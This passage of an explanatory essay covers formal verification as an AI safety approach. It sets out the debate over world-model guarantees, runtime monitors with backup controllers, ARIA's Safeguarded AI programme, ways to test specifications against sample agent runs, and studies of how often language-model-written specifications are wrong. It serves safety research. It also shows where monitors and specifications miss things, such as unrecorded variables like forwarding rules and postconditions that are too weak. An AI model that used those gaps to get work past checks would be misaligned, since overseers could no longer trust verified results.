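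Her example avoids the need for a whole-body simulation, but only if the specification tracks the right variable. Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A specification that records only whether a virus can enter cells would not cover this.

Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations depart from the model's predictions. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps, which is easier than proving a long run safe. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. However, the monitor can only detect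 errors in quantities that it observes.

He also objects that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but point to a need for rigorous guarantees about current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Ammann herself considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for settings such as electrical grids and supply chains.

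The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme that could provide demonstrations. Its original aim was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a shift towards a broader set of tools, including some for verifying software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and chose to focus on cybersecurity. ARIA attributes this decision to the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that world models failed, but it does postpone tests that might have helped settle the dispute.

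### Software, machines and people

The two sides disagree much less about software. Dickson thinks it is worth verifying the code of important systems, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives practical evidence from an American military research programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with a crew.

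Software is easier because a program can read its state directly. The table compares three kinds of requirement.

| Requirement | How a checker learns the state | What a proof has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Message 18 stays in Receipts | Reads the mail database | The tools do only what their descriptions state |
| A robot uses at most 5 units of charge | Reads a sensor | The sensor's error and the motor's energy use stay within known limits |
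| A supplier is not misled by an email | Has to ask or observe the supplier | A model of how the supplier will interpret the email |

Measurement error makes the check on the robot less precise. If its sensor can be wrong by up to 1 unit in either direction, the true loss could be up to 2 units more or less than the measured loss. A measured loss of at most 3 units proves that the robot met the limit of 5, and a measured loss of more than 7 proves that it did not. If the measured loss is between these values, the auditor cannot tell whether the robot met the limit.

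People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of actions a person might take and proving that the specification holds for all of them. This is sound if the set is large enough. But if the supplier might do anything at all after reading an email, the verifier cannot rule out a harmful reaction, so it could only approve a policy of sending no emails.

Designers can sometimes replace a physical requirement with one about software. In another comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro proposes that a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences from an approved list. A program can compare a requested sequence with the list, so the proof doesn't have to involve biology. A biosafety board would have to decide which sequences are safe, and engineers would have to make sure nobody could bypass the program.

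### Trying out a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, but its author can test it on runs whose correct verdict is known. Here are five runs for the original mail relation:

| Run | Should it pass? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, then moves invoice 17 | Yes | Pass |
| Does nothing | No | Fail |
| Archives the whole mailbox | No | Fail |
| Moves invoice 17 while a colleague deletes message 16 | Yes | Fail |
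| Moves invoice 17 and rewrites the text of message 18 | No | Pass |

The last two verdicts are wrong. The relation is too strict about the colleague's deletion, and the state has no variable for the text of a message.

The author should also check that the test runs cover every clause by deleting one clause at a time and seeing whether a verdict changes. In this set, deleting either sent′ = sent or the credit limit changes no verdict. The author therefore needs two more runs, one that sends an unwanted message and one that spends six credits.

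Another check is to look for unwanted outcomes that the relation permits. An automated solver can generate final states that satisfy the relation, and a person can review them. For the mail relation, the solver might produce a state with a balance of 1,000 credits, because the relation limits only decreases in the balance. Ammann suggests using AI systems to find such counterexamples.

A solver that searches only the recorded variables will never propose a forwarding rule if the state description has no variable for such rules. To find missing variables, the specification writer can list everything that each of the agent's tools can change. Testers can also run the agent on a copy of the whole system and check every changed file or database field, including those outside the state description. Neither method reveals what an outside company does with the data it receives.

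### How often machine-written specifications are wrong

Language models can now write formal specifications, so people increasingly have to review them instead of writing them. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them.

Some errors are easy to find because the verifier rejects the specification. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models mostly struggled to write specifications that compiled and were sufficient for a proof. Errors are more dangerous when verification succeeds. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should swap upper and lower case and leave other characters unchanged. A language model's specification passed verification, although it required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so turning "b"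 into "Q" would have been allowed. The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

Tests with known answers can catch postconditions that are too weak. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote such postconditions for programs that still passed verification, and the tests revealed the problem.

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed figures. Its system wrote specifications for 3,037 programming problems. Each had two postconditions, one that stated what a correct answer is and one that a computer could run on test cases. The tests included wrong answers designed to expose particular mistakes. After the specifications had passed the tests and a review by language models, the researchers tried to prove that the two postconditions always agreed. In doing so, they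 found and corrected errors in 31 problems.

An expert then reviewed 300 of the problems and found nine in which the two postconditions agreed but both misstated the problem. Similarly, if the mail relation and the program that checks it both left out the forwarding rules, a proof that they agree would still succeed.

The table includes a smaller check from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which language models wrote programs and proved that the programs met given specifications.

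| Specifications | What they had already passed | Errors found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Small random sample from the vericoding benchmark | A model had written a verified program for each | About 9% too weak, another 15% poorly translated |
| 3,037 programming problems | Tests and review by language models | 1% |
| 300 of these problems | The same, plus a proof that the postconditions agreed | 3% |
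| 100 specifications by two specially trained models | Tests and review by language models | 10% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the reviewers looked for different errors. All the errors in the last row were missing limits on the inputs. Such errors usually make a specification too demanding, so they are more likely to block a correct program than to let a faulty one through. Even a low rate matters to a company with many specifications. If 3% were wrong and the errors were independent, a set of 100 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong specification.

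Seeing the program can also mislead a model that is writing its specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a program without revealing whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were faulty. Some faulty programs passed verification because the specification was too weak, and others because the model had described what the program did instead of what it was required to do. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem. For an agent, it is therefore safer to write the relation before the run, because a model that sees a log in which the agent archived the whole mailbox might conclude that this was the task.

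These studies all concern programs, most of them short. The relevant state is usually just the input and the output, so there are few variables to leave out. Someone who specifies an agent's task also has to decide which parts of the world to record, and the error rates above do not include mistakes in that decision. There is much less evidence about agents. It includes the rules that Soteria's developers had to correct by hand and the few authorised writes that SABENCH's scorer wrongly flagged.
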